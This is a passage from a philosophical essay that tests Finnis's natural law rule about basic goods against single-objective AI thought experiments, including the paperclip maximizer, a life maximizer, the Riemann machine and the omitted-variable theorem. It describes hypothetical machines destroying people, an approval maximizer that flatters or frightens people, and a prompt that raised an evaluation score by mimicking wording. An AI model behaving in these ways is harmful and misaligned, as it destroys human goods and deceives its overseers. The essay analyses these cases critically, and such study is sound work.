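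McInerny suspects that Finnis denies that the basic goods form a hierarchy to protect another of his requirements, that we never choose directly against a basic good. McInerny thinks the denial is unnecessary, because a hierarchy would endanger that requirement only if it turned the lower goods into mere instruments. A good can serve a higher end and still be worth having for itself. Aristotle and Aquinas put contemplation at the top, but neither thought that anyone could do nothing else.

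Koons bases his ranking on an order in reality itself, in which life with God is above natural life and the life of the intellect is above the life of the senses. He infers that scientific knowledge is better than sensory perception, and that harmony with God is better than anything else. Finnis would object that we cannot determine what is most worth pursuing from a description of reality alone.

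### Priorities without a hierarchy

Grisez and colleagues agree that some interests should come first, but they think this is because morality requires it, not because some goods are more valuable than others. When one option is right and the other is wrong, a good person puts acting on conscience first. Family solidarity also has a natural priority, because human beings cannot survive without a community that cares for them. A child should therefore put its parents' legitimate commands before any other interest. Religion has a special role because, in their view, only a religious commitment can give a whole life a single purpose.

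They deny that this makes any good supreme, since no good comes first in every morally good choice. For example, a girl hurrying to the playground stops to help a confused old man who has wandered into a busy street. She is thinking only of his safety and has not yet grasped that she has a duty to help, so she does the right thing for the sake of life rather than conscience.

Shea has three objections to this explanation. It covers too few cases, because most of the comparisons people make don't rest on moral priorities. It also reverses the proper order, since natural law theory derives moral reasons from the goods and so should derive moral priorities from differences in their value. Finally, it addresses duty when the question is about well-being. The last objection is convincing in the case of the artist, who may have no duty to finish her painting even though finishing it would be much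 better for her than a run. The second is weaker. Children should obey their parents partly because they depend on them, and that explains the priority without implying that family life is worth more than other goods.

Another reply relies on commitments. Robert George, as Koons quotes him, denies that there is any objective standard for weighing the basic goods or their instances. But George and Finnis also hold that a person's earlier commitments can make some choices irrational. A doctor who has committed herself to her patients has a reason to be on the ward tonight instead of at the opera, even if she doesn't think health is worth more than music.

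Koons objects that a commitment cannot settle what people should do now, because they can always drop it. He overlooks Finnis's requirement of fidelity, which forbids abandoning general commitments lightly. Commitments can therefore settle many choices, but not which commitments to make in the first place. They are also no help with infants, who have not made any.

Koons also doubts that feelings can settle choices that reason leaves open. Finnis thinks people applying the Golden Rule must consult their feelings to know which burdens they would find too great to accept. Koons answers that feelings guide us only as evidence of what is really worth choosing, and that they conflict, since the option that attracts someone most today may not be the one they would enjoy most or regret least.

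The school also defends incomparability by appealing to free will. Boyle, Grisez and Olaf Tollefsen argued in 1976 that a choice is free only if reason cannot rank the options. If a person saw that one option was better, choosing the worse one would make no sense, so the choice would not be free. Koons replies that this would show at most that some options are incomparable. Other choices might be free because they follow from a character the person formed through earlier free choices. A person might also be free because they could have paid attention to different features of the options and so judged them differently.

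### Two claims with different support

Finnis's rule combines two claims. The first is that no basic good is worthless or merely a means. Finnis needs only his first two reasons to support it: each good is good in itself, and none reduces to another. Shea reports that all natural law theorists accept both reasons, and the claim is consistent with any of the rankings they have proposed. Someone who thinks contemplation is the highest activity must still count friendship as a reason for acting. Paul is therefore wrong whether or not the goods are ranked.

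The second claim is that no basic good ranks above the others, so anyone who ranks them discounts some and exaggerates the value of another. Finnis has not established this. Each good can seem the most important when we focus on it, even if the goods are not equal, and goods that share no common unit may still have an order. But his critics have not established a hierarchy either. Their best cases compare particular instances of the goods, which does not rank the goods themselves, and the traditional ranking depends on a disputed inference from the structure of reality to the value of goods.

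If Aristotle and Aquinas are right, Clare's ranking may be correct. If Finnis is right, she is mistaken about friendship, but she may have reached her view by studying Aristotle rather than following a feeling. It would then be odd to call her preference arbitrary in the sense of Finnis's 2011 remarks, where feelings deflect reason. It would be arbitrary only in his older sense, that no satisfactory reason supports it.

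A believer in hierarchy could even keep the wording of Finnis's rule. Exaggerating a good would then mean placing it above its true rank, and Clare would not be doing that. Finnis cannot use this explanation, so he has to say that people exaggerate a good when they treat the others as valuable only because they serve it, or when they mistake a personal priority for one that binds everybody. The same disagreement would affect anyone who tried to give each good a numerical weight in an objective function.

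Most of these writers agree that no basic good should take priority in every conflict. Shea's comparisons hold only when other things are equal, and Grisez and colleagues say that no good prevails in every morally good choice. Koons comes closest to an exception, but the only good he ranks above all others is harmony with God.

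## Which part of the rule does a paperclip maximizer break?

A paperclip maximizer breaks the part of Finnis's rule against leaving basic goods out of account, because its objective gives no weight to any of them. It does not break the part against exaggerating a basic good. Paul exaggerates one when he overrates knowledge, but paperclips are not a basic good, however highly the machine ranks them.

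Other single-objective machines break the rule in different ways. One that maximizes money overvalues something of secondary value, while one that maximizes the number of living people exaggerates an actual basic good.

### Leaving out every good

In Bostrom's later version, the paperclip maximizer starts out running a factory. It might ventilate the shop floor and pay for good doctors, because sick workers make fewer paperclips. But it would value their health only as a means, as the temple-building ruler values religion, and would switch off the ventilation as soon as robots could do the work. It therefore fails the first question of the test, whether the chooser values each affected good for itself.

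A paperclip maximizer also fails the fourth question, because it makes no allowance for any good in anyone's life. The second question, why a plan puts one good ahead of the others, doesn't apply, because the maximizer puts no basic good ahead of any other.

A paperclip is an instrumental good because it holds together papers that somebody needs. The maximizer goes on making paperclips even after it has turned the papers and the people into more of them, when paperclips are no longer useful for anything. So its mistake is not the miser's mistake of overvaluing an instrumental good, as a critic might argue.

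The charge that the machine leaves out basic goods rests on fewer disputed assumptions than any other charge under the rule. The word "arbitrary" does not qualify omission, so the charge does not require showing that the machine's preference lacks a reason or comes from a feeling. It also does not require the basic goods to be equal. Shea, McInerny and Koons all rank the goods in ways Finnis rejects, but none of them thinks that friendship or knowledge counts for nothing. The dispute about pleasure makes no difference either, because the machine leaves out pleasure too.

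### A plate of mud

Omission explains what the world loses to the machine, but not why paperclips seem such an absurd end. Finnis touches on absurd ends when he discusses urges, such as cruelty, that correspond to no basic good. He can often explain these urges as a distorted pursuit of a basic good. He suggests that cruel people may dominate others to feel real to themselves, which is an inverted pursuit of freedom and self-determination. When an urge has no such explanation and no illness behind it, he finds it as opaque as a demand for "a plate of mud for no reason at all".

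He gives no source for the mud, but it probably comes from *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In section 37 she questions the idea that a person can want anything whatever. She invites readers who believe this to tell someone that they want a saucer of mud. The other person will probably ask what for, and if the answer is "nothing, I just want it", a patient listener will try to find out what seems desirable about the mud, perhaps that it is a symbol or is somehow delightful. Anscombe calls a description of what makes something seem desirable a "desirability characterization", and she thinks the word "want" loses its sense without one.

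People can have good reasons to want paperclips, even millions of them. In the late 1990s, pupils at a middle school in Whitwell, Tennessee, began collecting paperclips to represent the Jews murdered by the Nazis, so that they could grasp how many six million was. The maximizer has no such reason for its goal. Its programmers' mistake explains why it makes paperclips but doesn't show that there is anything good about them.

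Having a pointless goal is a different fault from ignoring basic goods. A man who wanted a saucer of mud for no reason, but was otherwise a good friend and neighbour, would have one unintelligible desire but would not break the rule. Likewise, a machine could make one useless paperclip every morning without endangering the basic goods if it gave each of them due weight for the rest of the day. The paperclip maximizer is dangerous because its objective gives weight only to paperclips, and a machine with a much more sensible goal can have the same defect.

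### Money, approval and pleasure

It is easy to understand why a person would want money, approval or pleasure, unlike a plate of mud. The distinctive fault of a machine that maximizes one of them falls under the third question of the test, because the machine values a secondary thing for more than what it contributes to the basic goods.

Finnis accepts that, where there is reasonably a market, people can use currency to compare prices, costs and profits. A money maximizer goes wrong by treating the total as worth having regardless of what it can buy. The rich man in Luke's parable, by contrast, meant to use his wealth to eat and drink. If the maximizer ruined every buyer and seller, its money would buy nothing and be no more useful than the other machine's paperclips.

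In an endnote, Finnis describes an intelligent concern for reputation as closely interwoven concerns for truth, harmony with other people and practical reasonableness. An approval maximizer pursues approval without any of these concerns. The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives a parallel case in which a paperclip maximizer gets its reward from camera images of a big pile of paperclips, and so may learn to stare at photographs. A machine scored on approval could similarly flatter people, or frighten them into applauding, and raise its score without achieving anything that approval is supposed to signal.

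Philosophers disagree about whether pleasure is a basic good. Finnis thinks taking part in a good is worthwhile even without satisfaction. A pleasure maximizer would produce the satisfaction without the activity, perhaps by putting everyone into the tanks of Nozick's experience machine. It would overvalue something secondary on Finnis's list of goods, which leaves pleasure out, and exaggerate a basic good on Chappell's or Crowe's, which includes it. It breaks the rule on either list because its objective gives no weight to knowledge, friendship and the other basic goods.

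### The life maximizer

A machine whose objective function is the number of living human bodies could leave eight billion people free, in which case more than a million would die on the roads each year, or confine everyone indoors and prevent most of those deaths. Confinement scores higher, so the machine would choose it. Finnis lists road safety laws among the ways people pursue the good of life, and the machine would be pursuing part of the same good. But its objective function has no term for the friends people could no longer visit or the work they could no longer do.

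If it then finds that sedated people live longer and permanently sedates everyone, it serves the good of life badly. For Finnis, "life" covers every aspect of the vitality that puts a person "in good shape for self-determination", including the health of the brain, and a permanently sedated person is incapable of self-determination. So a machine that counts living bodies can fall short even on the one good it seems to serve. For a clear case of exaggeration, its objective would have to be keeping the greatest number of people healthy and alert, while still giving no weight to what they do with their health.

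Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947) explores a similar idea. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, its machines follow a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They interfere with every part of human life and lobotomize people who resist. The lobotomies may keep the patients calm and out of danger, but they destroy the good of practical reasonableness. Finnis includes inner peace of mind in that good, but only if it is not merely the product of drugs or indoctrination.

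People must be alive to enjoy the other goods, as the machine's defender could point out. But if life matters partly because it makes friendship and knowledge possible, that is a reason to protect life and then leave room for them, which the machine never does.

The life maximizer breaks the rule both by exaggerating the value of life and by leaving the other basic goods out of account. Every single-objective optimizer leaves out all the basic goods except, at most, one. Clare differs from all of them because she still visits her sick colleagues, even though she ranks knowledge above friendship.

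Finnis writes that only an "inhumane fanatic" believes that people have just one purpose, or just one way to flourish. He is arguing against theories on which people should maximize the total good, a total that could be measured if everyone had a single well-defined goal. He responds the same way to religious believers who say that people exist simply for the glory of God, asking whether that glory might not appear in any of the many ways people flourish. His remark about fanatics fits anyone who would deliberately build a life maximizer, whether or not it makes sense to call the machine a fanatic. It fits the paperclip maximizer poorly, because that machine's objective doesn't include even a narrow idea of how people flourish.

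### The Riemann machine

A similar thought experiment involves an AI that maximizes knowledge. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a scenario in which someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers to work on the problem, and humanity dies in the process.

Writers often attribute the Riemann hypothesis example to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory. *Instrumental convergence* credits him outright, while *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea is "possibly" his. In his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) warned that goal-achieving programs that make themselves more and more powerful could, through the slightest careless design, put their goals ahead of ours. But he took his examples from fiction, including *With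 Folded Hands*, and did not mention the Riemann hypothesis. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired, recalls Minsky saying in about 1990 that a machine trying to play perfect chess might turn the resources of the universe into computers. Minsky therefore probably had the general idea, but the Riemann version may come from another conversation or from someone who retold the story.

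Someone who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true needs no further reason for wanting it, but someone who wants the mud does. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) retells a legend in which Euclid rejects the demand for a further reason. When a student asked what he would gain from learning geometry, Euclid had a servant give him three coins and threw him out.

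A machine that pursues only the proof of one theorem is an imperfect example of exaggerating the value of knowledge. Finnis denies that every truth is equally worth knowing, and one theorem is a small part of knowledge. The machine would turn every telescope and library into material for its computers, sacrificing most of knowledge along with the other goods. Putting one project above everything else also breaks Finnis's separate requirement of detachment.

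In Bostrom's retelling of the story in *Superintelligence*, the Riemann machine turns matter into computers, including the bodies of the people who once cared about the answer. Finnis's basic goods are human goods, so a proof that no human being can ever read adds nothing to them. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a similar point that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1970. He imagined machines carrying on a complex society after human extinction, and thought it would apparently be pointless "because there would be no one there to be interested". So if everyone dies, the Riemann machine leaves knowledge out of account, as the paperclip maximizer does. It exaggerates knowledge only in a version of the story where it spares some mathematicians to study the proof.

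On 20 November 2026, as Yates recounts, Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI system. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that the checks do not explain the proof. People therefore know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't yet understand much of why. A machine with the single goal of settling the question would stop here, while anyone who cares about knowledge as a good would still have years of work to do.

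### Paperclips for a factory

Suppose a factory sells 100,000 boxes of paperclips a month and expects a steel shortage in the winter, so its software builds up three months' stock. The stock serves basic goods indirectly. A clinic, for example, uses the paperclips to keep its records in order, and the records help doctors treat patients. Because the stock's purpose depends on a real need, stock beyond a certain size would be wasteful. Finnis would treat this stockpiling as ordinary efficiency. He accepts cost-benefit analysis for choosing techniques to achieve a definite objective, within limits set by the other requirements.

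A maximizer has no such stopping point, but we could try to build the need into its goal. Petersen asks whether an object still counts as a paperclip if nobody could ever use it because all the paper and people have become paperclips too. He concludes that the machine is considerably less threatening if paperclips must have a reasonable chance of being useful. It would have to keep some paper and people. But it might also make those people file papers all day, since it would value them only as users of paperclips.

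Setting a fixed target doesn't solve the problem either. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that a machine told to make a million paperclips could never be completely certain that it had made enough, so it might keep using resources to check. Similarly, a machine whose only objective was to keep the factory supplied might take a hospital's steel to make a shortage slightly less likely. The factory's legitimate need makes it reasonable to stock paperclips, but the machine would still be ignoring the patients. Its choices will respect the other goods only if its objective, or someone supervising it, gives those goods weight.

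## Can a machine be called unreasonable for having one goal?

A paperclip maximizer could plan brilliantly and still be unreasonable by Finnis's standard, because using efficient means is only one of his nine requirements. But he wrote the requirements for human beings who make free choices, so they may not apply to a machine, though they certainly apply to the people who choose its objective.

### Two meanings of reasoning well

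Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. This seems to contradict Finnis, who holds that people grasp the basic goods by using their intelligence. On his view, a mind that understood things far better than we do should see that friendship and knowledge are worth pursuing.

Much of the conflict disappears because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to refer only to skill at planning and finding means to ends. *Arguing orthogonality published form* suggests "efficiency" as a better word for this skill, and Bostrom avoids "rationality" because some philosophers use it in a sense that already includes having sensible goals. Finnis grants that wicked people can have this skill. He writes that everyone knows about the "often very finely turned" rationality of mass murderers and drug addicts, but that we can still criticize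 their schemes as arbitrary and unreasonable.

Bostrom also leaves room for a view like Finnis's. Suppose there are moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them wants to act on them. A machine could still plan superbly yet lack the faculty needed to understand them fully. Or it might have another desire strong enough to override its beliefs about right and wrong. Finnis himself needs this second possibility, since he thinks people's feelings often lead them to act against goods they recognize.

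Sekatskaya (2026) similarly argues in *Against Coercion* that recognizing an obligation doesn't compel anyone to act on it, even if moral truths are as objective as mathematical ones. Yet she predicts that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow the objective values it discovered. Her argument undermines this prediction, because an agent that is free to do wrong might do so.

Finnis could accept a weaker version of the orthogonality thesis, that building a very capable system does not guarantee it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare (*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, 2025). *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis and calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. But Bostrom claims only that such a machine is possible, which it may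 be even if it is unrealistic.

Finnis thinks that anyone who acts deliberately must be seeking some form of good. But a paperclip maximizer might plan for centuries without seeking any basic good, so either Finnis is wrong about deliberate action or the machine's planning doesn't count as deliberate action.

Finnis would probably say that the machine's pursuit of its goal doesn't count as deliberate action, and that the goal is like a craving for a plate of mud, which someone might plan cleverly to satisfy without having any reason to. But if the machine never acts deliberately, it is hard to see how its actions could be unreasonable, any more than a craving could be.

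### From "irrational" to "unreasonable"

In 1980, Finnis accused people who treat a basic good as of no account of "irrationality". In 2011, he wrote that failing to meet his requirements is "not so much irrational as unreasonable, and wrong". The change helps him against Bostrom, who could cite a single-goal AI's flawless planning as evidence that it is perfectly rational, because Finnis could accept that and still call the AI unreasonable.

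In his postscript, Finnis also distinguishes two demands. Practical rationality requires people not to act pointlessly, which means starting from at least one basic reason for action and following it through. Morality requires the full reasonableness that his master principle describes. A robber who kills for money to spend on genuine goods meets the first demand but fails the second, so "unreasonable" describes him better than "irrational".

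A machine that locked everyone indoors to keep them alive would resemble the robber, since it would at least be pursuing a basic good. The paperclip maximizer starts from no basic reason, so it also fails the first demand. Finnis can therefore call it irrational as well as unreasonable, if those words apply to machines. He would mean that its efforts have no point, and Bostrom could accept that.

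### Rawls and the man who counts grass

Rawls reached a similar view of people with a single goal, and Finnis cites him for it. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) says that people want a dominant end, an aim that takes absolute precedence over all others, because their aims conflict and they often have no standard for deciding between them. Someone planning a holiday might want to see both the most famous church in Christendom, in Rome, and the most famous museum, in Paris. However carefully they analyse these desires, they may just have to choose. Like a machine's objective function, a dominant end would turn every such choice into a question about means, which anyone with enough information and skill at calculation could answer.

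Rawls thinks a person gives up too much by living for one dominant end. He discusses Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who held that people should prefer health to sickness, or a long life to a short one, only so far as it helps them serve God and save their souls. When the dominant end is more definite, such as wealth or political power, Rawls finds the fanaticism obvious. He concedes that giving everything up for one end does not strictly break the principles of rational choice, but "it still strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad".

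Rawls explains this reaction by saying that a person has many different kinds of aims, so serving only one of them disfigures the self. His explanation doesn't work for a paperclip maximizer, which has no other aims to sacrifice.

Rawls imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and makes a living solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls would first look for a hidden explanation, such as a neurotic aversion to company. But if it is the man's nature to enjoy only this, and nobody can change it, Rawls accepts that counting grass is his good. If Rawls's definition of a person's good also applied to machines, making paperclips would be a paperclip maximizer's good.

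Finnis would reject this definition, because he thinks friendship is good even for people who do not enjoy it. Yet under his rule, the grass counter is not necessarily unreasonable. Counting grass could be a modest form of play, and the man has little capacity for anything else. If he accepts that friendship is good and would stop counting to keep a child from running into the road, he is in much the same position as Anna, the historian who keeps to her archive. He would break the rule if he had the parks closed so that nobody could disturb the grass.

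### Could a superintelligence reason its way out?

Petersen argues that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer might become ethical simply by working out what its goal meant. His argument has six steps:

1. "Maximize paperclips" is too vague for anyone to program completely. The programmers would have to decide whether staples count, or clips too small to hold any paper, or clips in a simulated world.
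2. The machine must therefore learn its final goal.
3. The best way to learn it is to look for coherence among its beliefs and the possible versions of the goal.
4. Coherence requires agreement with its own future goals.
5. Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between the machine's future self and a separate successor.
6. Coherence also extends backwards, to the goals of the people who designed the machine, and through them to everyone else's goals.

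Petersen thinks a machine that reconciled everyone's goals to settle its own would be reasoning ethically. He takes the first five steps of his argument from views Bostrom already holds and adds the sixth himself.

The third step is meant to solve a puzzle that Petersen traces to David Hume. If a machine changes its final goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen replies that coherence can guide the change without being a goal itself. His example is Dickens's Scrooge, who comes to value good cheer over money and seems to have gained better values, not just different ones. But Scrooge's old values may have been perfectly coherent. Finnis would more naturally say that Scrooge came to see the value of friendship, which he had been ignoring.

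For the fourth step, Petersen uses Hortense, Sharon Street's version of the person who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks she looks more like two agents in conflict than one. This is a good argument against goals that change with the day of the week, but it doesn't apply to a paperclip maximizer, whose goal stays the same every day.

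Petersen admits an exception to the first step. Programmers might be able to specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, without telling the machine how to make one. The machine would then have nothing to learn about its goal, and Petersen agrees that we would be in serious trouble.

The sixth step is the weakest. A paperclip maximizer has a reason to give its successors the same goal, because successors with other goals would make fewer paperclips. It has no such reason to adopt its designers' goals, which would also lead to fewer paperclips. While it is still unsure what its goal is, it can treat the designers' intentions as evidence. Once it has settled on an answer, its reason to keep its goal unchanged is also a reason to stop reconsidering what that goal is.

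Petersen accepts that coherence alone does not make an agent decent. He cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering, so he needs the machine to take in everyone else's goals as well. But even a machine that did this could break Finnis's rule. Finnis denies that all desires have an equal claim to satisfaction, and says a reasonable person discounts the preferences of sadists. If everyone came to despise play, a machine that reconciled their goals would give play no weight, although play would still be a basic good.

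Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30%. He points out that several plausible claims are less plausible taken together. If his six steps were independent and each had an 82% chance of being true, for example, the chance that all six were true would be about 30%.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is also sceptical that a superintelligence would follow a goal so crudely. The paper describes asking an AI model what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model replied that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering without causing unnecessary harm. This is good evidence that a machine can understand why a cure would not justify every possible harm. But the model replaced the sole aim with a broader one, so we can learn little from its reply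 about a machine that really has only one aim.

### Goods for "anyone like me"

Under Finnis's theory, a superintelligence that completely understood the basic goods would still have surprisingly little reason to honour them. Finnis writes that each of the first principles of practical reason directs a person to something that is good "for me and anyone like me". On reflection, people realize that "anyone like me" means any human person. In his example, I see a stranger take a wrong turning and head for a cliff. I have a reason to shout a warning, even if we will never meet again, because the stranger's life is an instance of a good that I can also share in or lose.

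A machine cannot be healthy or get married, so it cannot reason from its own share in these goods to ours. It might know that health is good for human beings in the way a gardener knows that potash is good for tomatoes. But the gardener has a reason to use this knowledge, because she wants to eat the tomatoes or enjoys growing them, and the machine may have no such reason. Finnis also holds that people can attain the basic goods only through capacities that belong to human nature, which makes his account even harder to extend to a mind with a different nature.

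One reply to this objection is that a machine could share in some of the goods. If it could really know things, human beings would be like it in that respect, and it would have a reason to value our knowledge. It would also have to keep us alive, since only living people can know things. But it might run an excellent university without caring whether the students were lonely, because valuing knowledge doesn't require it to value friendship.

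Finnis's discussion of fairness offers some material for another reply. He recommends imagining an observer who sees all human affairs and cares equally about everyone's interests. He calls this a "benevolently divine viewpoint", so he evidently sees nothing incoherent in a non-human mind that cares about human good. But this observer is benevolent by definition, so the example gives no reason for a mind without benevolence to acquire it.

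We could also drop "like me" and say that moral truths bind every rational agent, including digital ones. Sekatskaya thinks they might, if they are objective. But this would be a different theory from Finnis's. He complains that Kant's idea of humanity is too thin because it leaves out the basic human goods, and an ethics for all rational agents would have to leave out at least the goods that only humans can share in.

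### Choosing without feelings or freedom

Finnis's two explanations of "arbitrary" give different results for a machine with no feelings. Preferring paperclips to people is arbitrary in his 1980 sense because no good reason supports it. It is not arbitrary in his 2011 sense, which requires something "sub-rational", such as a feeling, to deflect the chooser's reason.

Even if we stretch "sub-rational" to cover an objective that programmers stored in the machine's memory, that objective can deflect the machine's reasoning only if the reasoning was already directed toward something else. A machine that has only ever calculated how to make paperclips seems to have had no other aim from which it could be deflected.

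Only the charges of discounting and exaggerating a good depend on this difference. We could still say that a machine pursuing only knowledge leaves out friendship, but on the 2011 reading we could not say that it arbitrarily exaggerates knowledge.

Free choice is a bigger obstacle than feelings. Finnis holds that a choice between open alternatives is free only if nothing except the choosing itself settles which one a person takes. He rejects soft determinism, the view that a choice can be free even if earlier causes settled it. A maximizer's scores settle which option it picks. The bus company's software picked timetable C because its score of 941 was the highest, and it could not have picked B given the same scores. Finnis's requirements guide free choices, and a maximizer never makes a free choice in his sense.

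Sekatskaya defends the kind of view Finnis rejects. Roughly, she thinks agents are free if they act on their own aims without constraint and would have acted differently if their aims had been different. She expects more advanced AI systems to meet this standard. If she is right about freedom, a machine could be responsible for its choices, but it might still have no reason to care about human goods.

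### The people who choose the objective

These difficulties don't arise for the people who decide what a machine will maximize, because they are human, can share in the basic goods, and choose freely. Finnis applies the rule to parents and statesmen who make plans for others, and engineers who give a powerful machine its objective are also making a plan for everyone it will affect. The rule also applies to companies, which build most such machines, because Finnis holds that groups can act and that what each member does to carry out a shared plan is part of the group's action.

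Suppose two teams build identical machines to run paperclip factories, and each machine poisons a town's water. The first team never asked what its machine might do to anyone outside the factory. The second team asked, tested the machine for a year, talked to nearby residents, and missed an obscure fault. The first team broke the rule because it never considered whether its plan made reasonable allowance for other people's lives and health. The second team may have done nothing unreasonable. Bostrom's programmers mean well and make a mistake, but we can't say which team they resemble without knowing how they made it.

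Finnis accepts that every choice has side effects, that no one can be expected to foresee everything, and that it is often reasonable to disregard some side effects. But he says that people cannot reasonably ignore the causal structure of their projects. Someone who is open to all the basic goods will adjust a project to minimize its harmful side effects and to avoid serious and irreparable harm to anyone. He suggests that people ask whether they would have thought the act reasonable if they had been its victim. A team that had released a very powerful machine without knowing what it would do would find it hard to answer yes.

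Sometimes nobody chooses a machine's goal. Sekatskaya points out that engineers write the training procedure for today's language models, but not the concepts and rules of behaviour that the models acquire from it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* accepts that the goals a system learns may carry over imperfectly to new situations. But people still decide to train and release such a system, and the rule applies to those decisions. A company that released a system without asking what it had learned to pursue would be like the first team.

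We can still call the machine unreasonable in a borrowed sense, as we call a diet healthy because of what it does for the people who eat it. Similarly, a law is unreasonable if its makers had no good reason to pass it. A paperclip maximizer is unreasonable in this sense if its builders were unreasonable to give it that goal. But if they took every reasonable care, the machine could still destroy everything Finnis counts as good without anyone having broken his rule.

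## Does the rule explain the harm better than other accounts do?

Finnis's rule explains why it is wrong to ignore the basic goods, but a mathematical account of optimization better explains how ignoring them does so much damage. Some of Finnis's other requirements fit parts of the paperclip story more closely than this rule does. None of these accounts alone explains why a paperclip maximizer would kill everyone instead of just running a bad factory.

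### Variables that the objective leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a short version of the technical account in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. Russell compares this to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

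A system can push a variable to an extreme because that variable competes for resources with the variables in its objective, even if nothing in the objective penalizes it. The bus company's software removed the drivers' breaks because that time could be used to carry one more passenger.

Suppose a town has ten units of resources to divide between two goods, *a* and *b*, and each must get at least 0.01. Welfare is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises steeply at first and then more and more slowly. An even split scores ln 5 + ln 5 = 3.22. A machine that maximizes *a* alone will give 9.99 units to *a* and 0.01 to *b*, which scores ln 9.99 + ln 0.01 = −2.30.

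If the town starts with very little of *a*, the machine will look like a success for a while:

| *a* | *b* | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Raising *a* from 5 to 9 lowers the town's welfare by about one point. Raising it from 9.9 to 9.99 lowers welfare by more than two, because the town gives up most of the little *b* it has left for an increase in *a* that it would hardly notice.

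The result depends on the welfare formula. If welfare were *a* + *b*, every split would score ten, and the machine would do no harm by ignoring *b*.

### The omitted-variable theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove general versions of this result. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and has a utility function that increases with each of them. A robot has a proxy utility function, which stands in for the person's preferences but leaves out at least one attribute. The model also makes these assumptions:

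- Every attribute uses up some of a limited resource, so the world cannot contain unlimited amounts of everything.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot keeps changing the world until its score is as high as possible, or goes on raising the score forever if it has no upper limit.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This would increase the robot's score, so the world would not yet be in its final state.

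Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this is not surprising and that the final state need not be bad, since the lowest possible value of an attribute might be tolerable. Their second theorem shows that the outcome must be bad if, loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The robot will then eventually reduce the person's utility to any level, however low, as long as a missing attribute can fall far enough. They also prove that this guarantee fails without the condition.

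Diminishing returns can satisfy the condition. In the town, a little more of *a* adds welfare at a rate of 1/*a*, which falls from 0.2 when the town has five units to 0.1 when it has ten. As *a* grows, each further unit of *b* given up causes a larger loss.

Their own example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is hardest. The designers score the system only on revenue and engagement. Utility is the sum of the four amounts, and the squares of the amounts cannot add up to more than 100. Five units of each give a utility of 20. If the system puts everything into revenue and engagement, each reaches about 7.07, and utility is about 14.1. In their simulation, utility rose at first and then fell, whichever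 two attributes the designers scored.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that not every imperfect measure leads to disaster. If a measure rates every option ten points too high, the option with the highest score is still the best one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point, but also describes a changed prompt that raised an AI system's score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by getting it to mimic wording, without making it more precise at identifying defects.

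*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains when useless optimization becomes harmful. This depends on how often the measure makes huge errors compared with how often an option is exceptionally good. If huge errors are common enough, most of the top-scoring options score highly because of these errors, and choosing them makes things worse.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an instrumental goal, such as having money, or move on to the real goal. Suppose that reaching the real goal earns 100 points but commits the agent to 999 further steps that earn nothing, an average of 0.1 points per step. If the designers award just five points per step for staying at the instrumental goal, the agent earns the most by staying there forever. Finnis's rule already forbids valuing money for more than it contributes to the basic goods. The example also shows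 that even a slight overvaluation can stop an agent from ever using the money.

### Comparing the totals

The technical account measures harm by what people prefer. If everyone in the town stopped caring about *b*, the right welfare formula would contain only *a*, and the machine's choice would be best. If *b* is friendship, Finnis could still say that the town had lost something good. His theory therefore gives a reason to include friendship in the formula, whereas the technical account starts with the formula's contents already given.

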